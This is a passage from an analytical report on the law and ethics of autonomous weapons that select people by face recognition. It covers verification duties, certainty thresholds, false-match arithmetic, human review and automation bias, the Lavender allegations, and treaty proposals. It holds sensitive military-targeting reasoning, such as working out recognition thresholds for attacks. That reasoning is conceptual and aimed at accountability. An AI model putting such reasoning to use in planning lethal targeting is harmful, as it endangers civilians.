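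The duty applies to the particular person or object under attack. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. Everyone may agree that these are military targets, but the attacker must still find out whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry. The duty also lasts until the attack begins. Under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting a man on an approved target list does not fulfil it, and Norway requires its forces to identify him again if they lose sight of him.

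A mistaken killing does not by itself prove that the attacker broke this rule. When governments negotiated the treaty in the 1970s, one of two drafts said that attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified a military objective, and the other required only reasonable steps. Britain objected that "shall ensure" created an unrealistic absolute duty, and the governments agreed to require what is feasible. What is feasible depends on the time available, the danger to whoever collects more information, and the aircraft and analysts that the army can spare. A platoon under fire may have to decide in seconds, but a headquarters with a drone that can safely circle for another hour has much less excuse for not looking again.

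By the same logic, a crew that fires at a stranger without checking has failed to verify the target, even if he turns out to be an enemy commander.

### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. The treaty does not specify how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply, and Sari's survey shows that answers differ widely.

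| Source | Certainty required |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Seek more information even if the doubt is slight |
| Israel's Supreme Court | "Most thoroughly verified" information about a civilian said to be fighting |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not a lawful target |
| United Kingdom | Treat the person as a civilian if the doubt is substantial |
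| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than speculation |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's standard as unworkable because slight doubt almost always remains in war. NATO uses "reasonable certainty" in its definition of positive identification. None of these sources gives a percentage for its standard.

The United States has at times adopted a stricter policy than the law requires. In May 2013 President Obama approved rules for killing terrorism suspects outside areas of active hostilities. They required "near certainty" both that the target was present and that the attack would not kill or injure non-combatants. American intelligence agencies use a scale on which "nearly certain" means 95–99%, but the 2013 rules did not refer to it. If "near certainty" meant 97%, an air force that attacked 100 people separately would still expect to misidentify three of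 them.

An attacker who is nearly certain can also be mistaken. In January 2015 an American drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of them.

President Trump loosened the rules in 2017, and President Biden restored near certainty in 2022. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Trump had again relaxed the limits and given commanders more freedom to choose targets. The Pentagon did not publish the new rules, so the *Law of War Manual*, last revised in July 2023, is the best public guide to the American position in 2026. Some recent practice does not depend on identity at all. In October 2025 Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress, said that Pentagon officials had told lawmakers they did not need to positively identify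 the individuals on suspected drug boats before attacking them. (Many lawyers dispute that the law of armed conflict applies to those boats in the first place.)

### Turning a standard into a threshold

Suppose an army decided that "reasonable certainty" meant a 95% chance of having the right man. It could then work backwards to the performance it needs from the software:

highest acceptable false match rate = recognition rate × odds before the match ÷ odds required

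A 95% chance corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If the software recognizes the man 90% of the time, and he is known to be one of ten people in a house, it can falsely match at most about one person in 190 and still reach those odds. In the earlier crowd of 10,000, it can falsely match at most about one in 211,000. The legal standard is the same in both places, but the similarity threshold has to be much stricter in the crowd. A manufacturer therefore can't set one threshold that gives "reasonable certainty" everywhere. The commander would have to estimate how likely the man was to be there and adjust the threshold, and an error in that estimate could make it too strict or too loose.

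The calculation also covers only identity. Suppose the army is 95% sure that this is the man on the list, and 90% sure that the listed man still fights for the group. If the two doubts are unrelated, the army is only about 86% sure that both are true. Improving the camera cannot raise that figure above 90%.

The choice of 95% also needs a justification, and one way to find one is to compare the harm of each mistake. If killing the wrong person is *k* times as bad as letting the right one go, an attack makes sense only when the chance of having the right person exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). That is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 95% if killing the wrong person is 19 times as bad. The law does not set a value for *k*. Largely for this reason, Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a single threshold, since the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and the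 danger of misidentification. Nyagudi similarly remarks that different operations need different levels of confidence.

An army can lower a sliding standard whenever it badly wants to kill someone. Armies could still set a minimum as a matter of policy, for example by forbidding any attack on an individual whose identity is less than 95% certain and publishing how they calculate that certainty. Investigators could then at least check whether the army had kept to the minimum.

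### Sari's account of verification in stages

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that armies select targets in stages, though definitions of autonomous weapons usually present "selecting" a target as one act. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, political leaders approve the kinds of target. Staff collect intelligence on particular candidates, and others test its quality. Commanders, with legal advice, decide which candidates are lawful targets and rank them. Just before the attack, the crew must confirm that what it sees is the target on the list. When a target appears unexpectedly, a small team goes through similar steps quickly.

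Sari likewise divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the law permits an attack, and confirming that the person or object in view is the one the attacker assessed. For a named man, analysts might gather phone records and informants' reports, question whether one informant has a grudge, and ask a lawyer whether the man's role in the group makes him a lawful target. A face match mainly helps with the last part, confirmation. It cannot show whether the informant is honest or whether the man is a lawful target, so it is not sufficient verification even for Sari, a lawyer who is fairly open to autonomous weapons.

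Sari's example of a simple autonomous weapon is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives onto a radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy abandons the attack. The signal identifies the target and is also evidence that an enemy radar is operating at that moment. A face match doesn't provide similar evidence that a man is still fighting, because his face will still match after he has left his group or put up his hands.

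Sari concludes from these stages that if a weapon is to choose among targets that nobody has yet located, its operators cannot finish verifying them at launch. The ICRC, by contrast, maintains that only humans may make the legal assessments and that they must do so before activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out. Sari replies that nobody can classify an individual whom the weapon hasn't yet found. If the law reserved classification to humans, every weapon that chooses its own targets would be illegal, a conclusion that neither the ICRC nor most governments accept.

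Sari would therefore let a machine do any part of verification that it can do well enough. In this view, a weapon that holds its fire when its confidence is low would be applying the rule on doubt. But if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, they must take part, other things being equal.

The ICRC has a partial answer to this dilemma. A commander who sends a weapon for one hour into a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships has judged every possible target in advance, without knowing which one the weapon will hit. The ICRC wants limits on target type, area and duration so that an advance judgement can cover what happens later. Some scholars also accept the conclusion that Sari considers absurd. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law requires attackers to exercise discretion and machines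 cannot.

Sari's treatment of doubt has a more serious problem when the weapon relies on faces. Holding fire at low confidence respects the rule only if the confidence score measures the kind of doubt the rule covers. A very high similarity score does not show whether the man has left the group. Sari partly concedes this when discussing weapons that recognise vehicles by their appearance, whose reliability depends on how well the learned features indicate the legally important ones.

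Part of the dispute doesn't apply to a weapon sent after one named man, because the attackers can assess his role before launch. They still can't know what he will be doing when the weapon finds him, or who will be near him. Sari thinks current AI is not sophisticated enough to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The weapon could send its pictures to a person to weigh these, or it could call off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Calling off the attack could work if the man sometimes walks alone in the hills, but it would make the weapon almost useless in a market.

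### Wood's defence of imperfect weapons

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, December 2025), Wood argues that a machine can be lawful to use even if it sometimes mistakes a civilian for a fighter, because the law has never set a standard of zero errors for any weapon. The law binds the people who attack and judges them by the information reasonably available to them at the time. It permits attacks that they know will kill some civilians, provided they aim at a military target, take feasible precautions and do not expect excessive harm.

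Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city, which contains soldiers and five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. The attacker has a guided bomb that would kill everyone inside, and a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone would probably kill three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that if the command centre is important enough to justify the bomb, the attacker may use the drone, and must prefer it to the bomb because it would kill fewer civilians.

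Critics can answer that the bomb kills the secretary because she is near the target, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that the drone only carries out a process that the attacker set in motion and aimed at the command centre, so the drone itself does not attack anyone in the legal sense.

This reply depends on treating the whole building as the target. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to each person the weapon selects. If so, the attacker has to ask whether the drone's check on the secretary was good enough. Both authors are sympathetic to autonomous weapons, but they disagree on this basic point. Sari's reading seems better suited to a weapon that tells people apart, because such a weapon selects each person separately.

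The comparison also works only because the bomb would be lawful. When an army is looking for one man in a crowded street, bombing the street would normally be unlawful, so killing fewer people than the bomb would doesn't justify using a drone. The fair comparisons are with sending soldiers to try to arrest him, waiting longer, or not attacking.

Wood is right, though, that some expected error is compatible with the law, and that an army should compare a weapon with its real alternatives, including human soldiers, who also shoot the wrong people. But Wood's defence gives little support to weapons that recognise faces. In wars without uniforms, Wood would have a cautious weapon treat everybody as a civilian until it has conclusive evidence that they are taking part in the fighting, such as their pointing a gun at troops. This method relies on recognising conduct and does not use a watchlist.

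### A drone, with and without a commander

Rosenzweig and Pacholska, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, a journal produced by the ICRC, bring the question down to a single match. They set out two scenarios:

- A drone scans an area for a wanted man and matches his face. The commander of an elite unit on the ground then gives the order to kill him.
- An armed drone has orders to kill a wanted woman when she is alone in a secluded place. It matches her face and attacks without asking anyone.

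They assume in both cases that the attack would be lawful if the identification is right, so identity is the only open question. They see no legal difference between the scenarios if the commander acts on the match at once. The commander matters only if he can corroborate the result, so the mere presence of a human in the chain proves very little.

They add that corroboration takes time and may expose soldiers to danger, and that tired, frightened people make mistakes. They argue that there "seems to be no need" for a human check, especially when time is short, if the pictures are of high quality and the machine confirms identities more accurately than humans, whose accuracy they put at 97.53%. In their conclusion, they say the machine would also have to beat humans in poor field conditions. They do not think it can do so yet, and they describe a human in the loop as probably the only available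 safeguard for now.

### Where the 97.53% comes from

Rosenzweig and Pacholska took the figure from a 2017 news item in the trade publication Biometric Update, *Ping An Technology developing AI face recognition technology with record results*. It reports that a Chinese company's software scored 99.60% on a public benchmark, compared with 97.53% for the human eye, a figure that was already eight years old.

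It comes from an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2009), computer scientists who wanted to know how much their own software could improve. They took 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of about 13,000 photographs of 5,749 people, mostly celebrities and other public figures. For each pair, ten paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website judged whether the photographs showed the same person and said how confident they were. The researchers averaged the ten answers.

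| What the workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 99.20% |
| A tight crop of the face | 97.53% |
| The photograph with the face blacked out | 94.27% |

In the last row, people got about 94% of the pairs right without seeing the faces, using clues such as hair, clothing and a shared background. Even the tight crop sometimes left parts of the hair and ears visible, and some workers may have recognized the celebrities.

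So 97.53% is the accuracy of ten people's pooled judgement on cropped pictures, mostly of the kind that news photographers take. One soldier looking at a drone video could do worse, since he has a worse picture and nobody to average with, though somebody who knows the wanted man well could do better, because people recognise familiar faces far better than those of strangers.

The figure is also a very lenient standard for machines. Half of the benchmark's pairs show the same person and half show different people. If errors were equally common in both halves, 97.53% accuracy would mean a false match for about one stranger in 40, or about 250 innocent people in the crowd of 10,000.

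*DeepFace* (Taigman and colleagues, 2014) reported a score of 97.35%, and by the time of *DeepVisage* (Hasnat and colleagues, 2017) the best systems had passed the human score on this benchmark. Yet in 2025 the FarSight system still failed to recognise more than half of the listed people by face in long-range and drone footage. The benchmark's creators warn on the *Labeled Faces in the Wild* website that a good score does not show that software is ready for use.

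The reasoning is wrong as well as the number, because a check can be worth having even if the checker is less accurate than the machine. A person who wrongly approved one in ten of the machine's false matches would still reject the other nine. As with a second machine, the value of the check depends on whether the person repeats the machine's errors and on how many correct matches he rejects.

### How well people compare strangers' faces

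Most people are worse at matching faces than they expect. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which Burton, White and McNeill published in 2010, volunteers judge whether two clear, front-facing photographs, taken minutes apart with different cameras, show the same person. Guessing would give a score of 50%. Volunteers averaged about 90% on the full test and about 81% on a shorter version with the 40 hardest pairs.

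Professional experience does not necessarily make people better at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White and colleagues (2014) asked 30 Australian passport officers to compare live people with photographs on cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of those that showed the right person. On another matching task, they did no better than students. Accuracy varied widely between officers, but length of service did not explain the differences.

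Suppose officers with those error rates had reviewed the matches in the crowd of 10,000, where the better system produced an average of about ten false matches and 0.9 correct ones. They would have approved about 1.4 of the false matches and 0.85 of the correct ones. The share of matches that were correct would have risen from 8% to about 38%, so most of the approved attacks would still have hit the wrong person.

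Even that is probably optimistic, because face recognition software shows its reviewers the people who look most like the target, not random strangers. White and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, with candidate lists that real software had drawn from a large passport database. People made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

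Forensic examiners are the best evidence that human review can work. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues showed 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 57 examiners, and to students and other groups. They scored each participant on how reliably he or she rated same-person pairs above different-person pairs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The median was 0.93 for examiners and 0.68 for students, and the best software scored 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that software's gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings.

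Combining the examiner's judgment with the software's worked because the two tended to make different mistakes and the examiner had formed an opinion without seeing the software's. The examiners had three months and their usual tools. A drone operator might have less than a minute, and would almost certainly have a worse picture.

### What happens when people see the machine's answer

In most real systems, the reviewer learns what the machine has decided before looking at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how this affects judgment by asking 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale. The source named on the label made no difference, even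 though the volunteers said they trusted the computer more.

When the volunteers saw a label, they became more inclined to agree with it, but they were no worse at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones. This suggests that telling reviewers to pay closer attention would not solve the problem.

Carragher and Hancock (2023) ran five experiments in which people made the final decision with help from a system that simulated the answers of real face recognition software. The system was right more than 90% of the time. Its help made people more accurate than they were alone, but still less accurate than the system alone. People often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that most people find easy, and they overruled many of its correct answers. This is the best experimental support for Rosenzweig and Pacholska's doubts about the human check, and much stronger evidence than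 the 97.53% figure.

None of these volunteers had to decide whether to kill anyone. Having to do so might have made them more careful, or more eager to share the responsibility with a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) came a little closer to a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, where 9,000 adults in nine countries classified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too heavily, while those who knew the most were less inclined to, which gives some reason to think that training helps.

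### Lavender

The best-known allegation that a human check was merely nominal concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. Yuval Abraham reported on it in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It based the score on features common among known militants, such as being in certain WhatsApp groups or changing phones often. At its peak, it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects.

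According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly, and then allowed wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The people Lavender was known to have listed wrongly included police and civil defence workers, people with the same name as a militant, and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

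The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and said the system in question was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said analysts had to examine each target independently and establish that it met the requirements of the law. The Guardian then reported on a recorded talk from 2023 in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool that searched for militants by their resemblance to known ones. The officer also stressed that people made the decisions.

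No outsider has seen the sample or the records of the checks, so the figures rest on the officers' word. Six people described the same practice, which is substantial evidence that it existed in some units but can't show how common it was. The recorded talk makes the denial of any such tool hard to accept, at least as a description of what the military had built. The talk does not contradict the claim that analysts checked the results.

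If the 90% is correct, about one marked person in ten was not a militant, or about 3,700 of 37,000 people. (This is a share of the people marked, so it already takes the base rate into account.) The check that the officer described could have removed only some of them. If a quarter of the people wrongly marked were women, removing them would reduce the share of errors from 10% to about 7.7%. Spending longer checking whether the target was a man would have found no more errors, because a man carrying a militant's old phone would still pass.

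### Checks that add information

The value of a check depends on how much more likely it is to approve a right target than a wrong one. The passport officers approved 94% of genuine photographs and 14% of false ones, so their approval multiplied the odds that a photograph was genuine by nearly seven. In the invented figures for Lavender, confirming that the target was a man multiplied the odds that he was the right target by 1.33. Approval from a reviewer who approves everything leaves the odds unchanged.

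A person who approves a match using the same video and watchlist photograph as the software, with its score on the screen, is therefore a weak check. They can catch a blurred frame or an obvious difference in age, but if an analyst put the wrong photograph on file, neither they nor a second run of the software can reveal the mistake.

Consulting more records does not help either if they all share the same mistake. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency had meant to hit a nearby Yugoslav arms agency but had worked out its location wrongly. Officials checked the target against databases of places to avoid, but these still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. Before the attack, an intelligence officer raised doubts that the building was the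 arms agency, but nobody stopped the bombing. Asking someone who had recently visited the embassy would have been a better check than consulting more databases.

A second source helps when it could have contradicted the first. The Danish military manual calls for several types of information about a target, preferably independent of one another. For a named man, that might mean adding a photograph from his family or a relative's DNA to the photograph in an intelligence file. To check his role rather than his identity, an army could ask somebody who had dealt with him recently, which the unit behind the Takhar strike apparently never did.

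Only fresh intelligence, such as a report from a former fighter's new employer, can show that a correct judgement has gone out of date. Someone has to look for it, because an analyst who searches only for signs of guilt will not find it.

Waiting can reveal new facts, such as a child coming out of the house, but it helps little if the people watching have already made up their minds. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American drones followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. Analysts mistook the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for an attacker and his water containers for explosives. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Kenneth McKenzie later said the strike team had been reasonably certain that the car was a threat. An Air Force investigation attributed the mistake partly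 to confirmation bias and found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch. It recommended assigning someone in the room to argue against the team's interpretation.

Such a person needs the authority to delay the attack and access to information other than the video, and should form an independent view before hearing the machine's, as the examiners did. This takes time and usually a working radio link. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers a drone that normally identifies targets through its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. Devitt argues that if the drone loses contact and has only its camera left, it may no longer have enough justification to attack and may have to withdraw. A weapon designed to hunt people from an on-board watchlist while the enemy jams its communications would be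 in that position from the start.

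## Proposals to ban, limit or permit weapons that identify people

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons that recognise and kill people. Some governments and campaigners want to prohibit such weapons before armies use them, while others would leave each army to judge them under existing law. In November 2026 the members of a United Nations weapons convention agreed to spend another two years drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

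### What the main parties want

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit every autonomous weapon that targets people directly. ICRC (2026), a working paper published in August, would restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars, which are military in themselves, unlike a farmhouse that fighters are using temporarily. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 organisations, also asks governments to prohibit what it calls anti-personnel systems (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Either ban would cover a weapon that killed someone based on a face match, however accurate it was. A soldier could still use face recognition to find someone if a person then decided whether to attack.

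France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's control, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, an AFP report from November 2026. How much control the commander needs depends on the system and the operation.

Jurist, a legal news service, reports that at the November conference the United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty, and Russia held that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. The ICRC partly agrees with Russia. Its position paper, ICRC (2025), argues that existing law already strictly limits autonomous weapons and rules out some types. The ICRC wants new rules mainly to make these limits clear to developers and users.

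The differences between national positions on doubt support the ICRC's argument. An army that followed the Norwegian standard could attack a man who was 60% likely to be a lawful target, but one that followed the French standard presumably could not. A treaty would remove that difference only if it stated how certain an attacker must be.

The ICRC also argues for acting early. Its March paper (ICRC 2026) cites the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers, both adopted before armies had used the weapons widely. The laser ban is an encouraging precedent because the United States and Russia both joined it, but it is easier to check than a ban on weapons that identify people would be. A blinding laser is a distinct piece of equipment, whereas an army could add face recognition to an armed drone with a software update, and an inspector might see no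 difference.

### Fewer dead bystanders, or more attacks

The case for permission is strongest where the alternative is a large bomb. Israel killed Salah Shehadeh in 2002 with a one-ton bomb that also killed more than a dozen other people. A small drone that recognised him when he was alone in the street might have killed only him, and no soldier would have had to enter Gaza City. An American white paper from 2018 claims more generally that automated identification and tracking can let weapons hit military targets "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2024). If that is right, a ban would lead to the deaths of bystanders whom a more selective weapon would have spared.

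Supporters of a ban can answer that most of this benefit comes from the small warhead and the identification, not from removing the human decision. A pilot could look at the match and fire the same drone. The ban would prevent only those attacks in which nobody could make the decision, usually because the target would disappear too soon or the enemy had jammed the link. Jamming is common enough in Ukraine that losing these attacks would matter militarily, but a jammed link also prevents anyone from calling off the weapon if, for example, the target picks up his daughter.

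Total bystander deaths also depend on the number of attacks. Suppose bombs kill an average of five bystanders per attack, and recognition drones kill an average of one for every two attacks. The drones would kill fewer bystanders overall only if the army made fewer than ten times as many attacks with them. A large increase in attacks is plausible because small drones are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, but an army knows the faces of only a limited number of enemies.

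There is no documented use of an autonomous weapon that selects people by face, so nobody can compare its record with that of a bomb or a patrol. Supporters' claim that it would save bystanders and opponents' claim that it would lead to many more attacks are both predictions. The best available evidence concerns accuracy, and for now it weighs against permitting such weapons, because published long-range tests show far too many errors for a search of a crowded street.

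### Human dignity

Other objections would remain even if the weapon never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch calls it "digital dehumanization" when people are reduced to data that a machine then acts on. According to Gulf News, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously. On this view, someone who deliberately kills a person should at least have considered him as a person and been able to hold back. The weapon only compares a list of numbers from his face with another list, and its operators might not learn for hours that it had killed him.

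One reply is that a gunner who shells a map reference usually can't see the people there either, and the law allows this if they are lawful targets. Somebody also considered the wanted man before adding him to the weapon's target list, perhaps for much longer than a gunner considers anyone. A recognition weapon is also at least meant to distinguish one person from another, unlike a landmine, which kills whoever steps on it.

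This reply is fairly strong when the match is right but much weaker when it is wrong, because the weapon has then singled out a stranger whose death nobody considered. The commander neither chose him as a target nor counted him among the bystanders the attack might harm. Error rates therefore matter to the dignity argument too, although no measurement can settle whether killing the right man this way wrongs him.

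Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) reports a testable criticism of "signature strikes", which are attacks on unnamed people whose behaviour fits a pattern. Critics say the categories behind these strikes are gendered and racialised, and that they weaken the protection of civilian men of "military age". A watchlist partly avoids this problem because it names individuals, but Grother's figures suggest that its false matches would mostly be men from the same places as the people listed.

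### Assassins and police

Public figures are easier to find by face than the militants whom defenders of the proposal have in mind. There are thousands of good photographs of a president, a judge or a television reporter, and such people often appear in public at announced times, while a militant who hides from drones may have left only one old photograph.

Geneva Academy's *New Report Highlights Risks Posed by Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2024) introduces a brief by Leif Monnett on how autonomous weapons could spread to other states and to armed groups. Monnett would prohibit facial recognition in these weapons because it makes targeted killing easier. This prohibition is narrower than the ICRC's proposed ban because it would still allow an autonomous weapon that fired at any human shape. Such a weapon might well be worse for civilians, so the narrower ban makes sense only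 alongside other limits.

Attackers used explosive drones to try to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as he spoke at a parade in August 2018, and Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, at his Baghdad home in November 2021. Both men survived, and neither attack is known to have used face recognition. Face recognition would have let the attackers release a drone and leave instead of guiding it by radio.

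In 2019 Moscow police used face recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a protester. He was fined, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The case is good evidence that governments use face recognition to find critics, but it is not evidence that they would put it in weapons.

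Opponents of a ban reply that assassins ignore treaties and can buy drones and face recognition software, so a ban would mainly restrain armies that take the law seriously. This is a good reason not to expect much protection from a treaty alone. Still, a reliable weapon of this kind would need a stabilised long lens, good tracking and extensive testing, which a small group would find difficult to manage. If arms companies could not legally develop and sell such a weapon, fewer people could get one.

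### Rules for the data

Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published in March 2026, calls for a binding treaty with data protection rules. The group is concerned that armies combine biometric and military records with social media posts and commercial data, and that national security exemptions leave much of this outside data protection law. It wants limits on the data a weapon can use, transparency requirements, and an end to "national security" as a blanket excuse for avoiding oversight. It also fears that these systems will spread to policing and border control.

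The American database in Afghanistan and Iraq could include people who had only registered to vote or applied for work. Privacy International warns that more data does not mean more accuracy. Adding names to a watchlist does increase false matches, but having several recent photographs of the same wanted man usually makes matching more accurate.

Lawyers who favour face recognition in targeting argue that the human right to privacy does not forbid an army to use biometrics in combat. Even if they are right, it is hard to extend to targets a safeguard that civilian data protection law often provides, which is letting people see what an organisation holds about them and ask it to correct mistakes. An army won't tell a commander that he is a target, and Ahmad Zaidan could not get a court to examine whether he was on an American kill list. An independent inspector with access to secret files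 could check entries without warning the people listed, but this would protect an innocent man only if the inspector checked his entry in time.

### Reviewing the weapon and its watchlist

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The organisation Article 36 is named after this rule. The state does the review itself and need not publish the result. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

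Reviewers normally judge a weapon by its expected use. A rifle passes even though a soldier could use it to shoot a prisoner. This approach works less well for a weapon that selects its target from data the army loads after the review. The same drone could be fairly safe with ten well-documented commanders on its list and very unreliable with 10,000 names from old police files.

A useful review would therefore have to cover the list as well as the drone:

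| Subject | Questions for the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Recognition | How often does it match the wrong person at the range, angle and light of real use, among people from that area? |
| Threshold | Who estimates how likely the wanted person is to be there, and who adjusts the threshold to fit? |
| Entries | What evidence shows that each person is a lawful target, and who confirmed that the photograph shows him? |
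| Length | How many names can the list hold before false matches become too common? |
| Age | When does an entry expire if nobody renews the evidence? |
| Removal | Can the operators delete a name after launch, even if the enemy jams the link? |
| Last check | Will the weapon hold fire if the person surrenders, lies wounded or stands among civilians? |

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, proposes that states review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. New recognition software would clearly count. Adding one name to the weapon's target list looks more like an ordinary targeting decision, and the commander must verify the target anyway. Expanding the list from ten names to 10,000 should count as a change to the weapon, because it can make a false match about a thousand times as likely.

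A database used to identify people might need its own legal review. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the definition that the expert group adopted in September 2026, which covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari argues that under the looser wording, a sensor or data system that is not itself a weapon may count as part of one because it can feed information into an attack, and so may need a review under Article 36. It is unclear whether governments intended this.

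It would be sensible for a weapons review to cover any biometric database the weapon uses to identify people. An army may have built its database to keep intruders out of its bases, so nobody would have reviewed it as part of a weapon. Once the database is connected to an armed drone, a mislabelled photograph could lead the drone to kill the wrong person. But the same interpretation of what needs review could cover almost any camera on a military network, and reviewers with that much to examine may not do it properly.

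### The American directive and Anthropic's refusal

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous weapons, is also the main American policy on them. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. The directive does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This standard does not require a person to approve each attack.

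The weapon must also keep to the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator, according to the Congressional Research Service. A drone that has lost its radio link and can't reach an operator would have to break off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this when the military need is urgent. The directive exempts some defensive weapons that attack incoming missiles and other equipment, but a weapon that targets people would not qualify.

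The weapon might also escape the senior review by being classed as semi-autonomous. The directive applies that class to weapons intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A developer could argue that an operator selects a man by putting his name and photograph on a list. The better reading is that the operator selects a name, and the weapon selects which person in view to match to it. If the match is false, the weapon kills someone no operator selected. The directive would be clearer if it included this reading.

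In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude AI models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's most advanced general-purpose AI models are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, Gulf News reports. He did not rule them out for the future, so his position is much closer to the directive's demand for testing than to the ICRC's proposed ban.

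Amodei's statement has some credibility because Anthropic was turning down a powerful customer, but he gave no error rates for weapons. The statement is also only indirectly relevant to face matching, which a small specialised network can do. Anthropic's doubts apply most directly to the judgements that a face match leaves open, such as whether the man is surrendering or whether the people beside him are children, where a general model would be more useful.

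### The UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands drafted elements of possible rules on autonomous weapons.

The December 2025 draft does not mention biometrics, faces or watchlists. It asks states to prevent and reduce, as far as possible, both "unintended bias, including bias in data sets" and automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer. It sets no maximum level for either, so an army could comply while using a system that mistook one Kenyan for another far more often than one Pole for another, as long as the army had tried to reduce the difference.

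The draft also does not expressly ban targeting people. One line says that states should restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would exclude human targets, but governments probably did not understand it that way. At a consultation in January 2026, some participants asked for an explicit ban (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). In August the ICRC was still asking for one, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the group was not discussing the issue.

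Changes continued until the last night. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September meeting, records In den Bosch's reasons for removing a paragraph. Some governments objected to the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties they already had. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing. The December draft had included a rule against states making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. Losing such a rule matters most to those who fear that these weapons will reach assassins and repressive governments.

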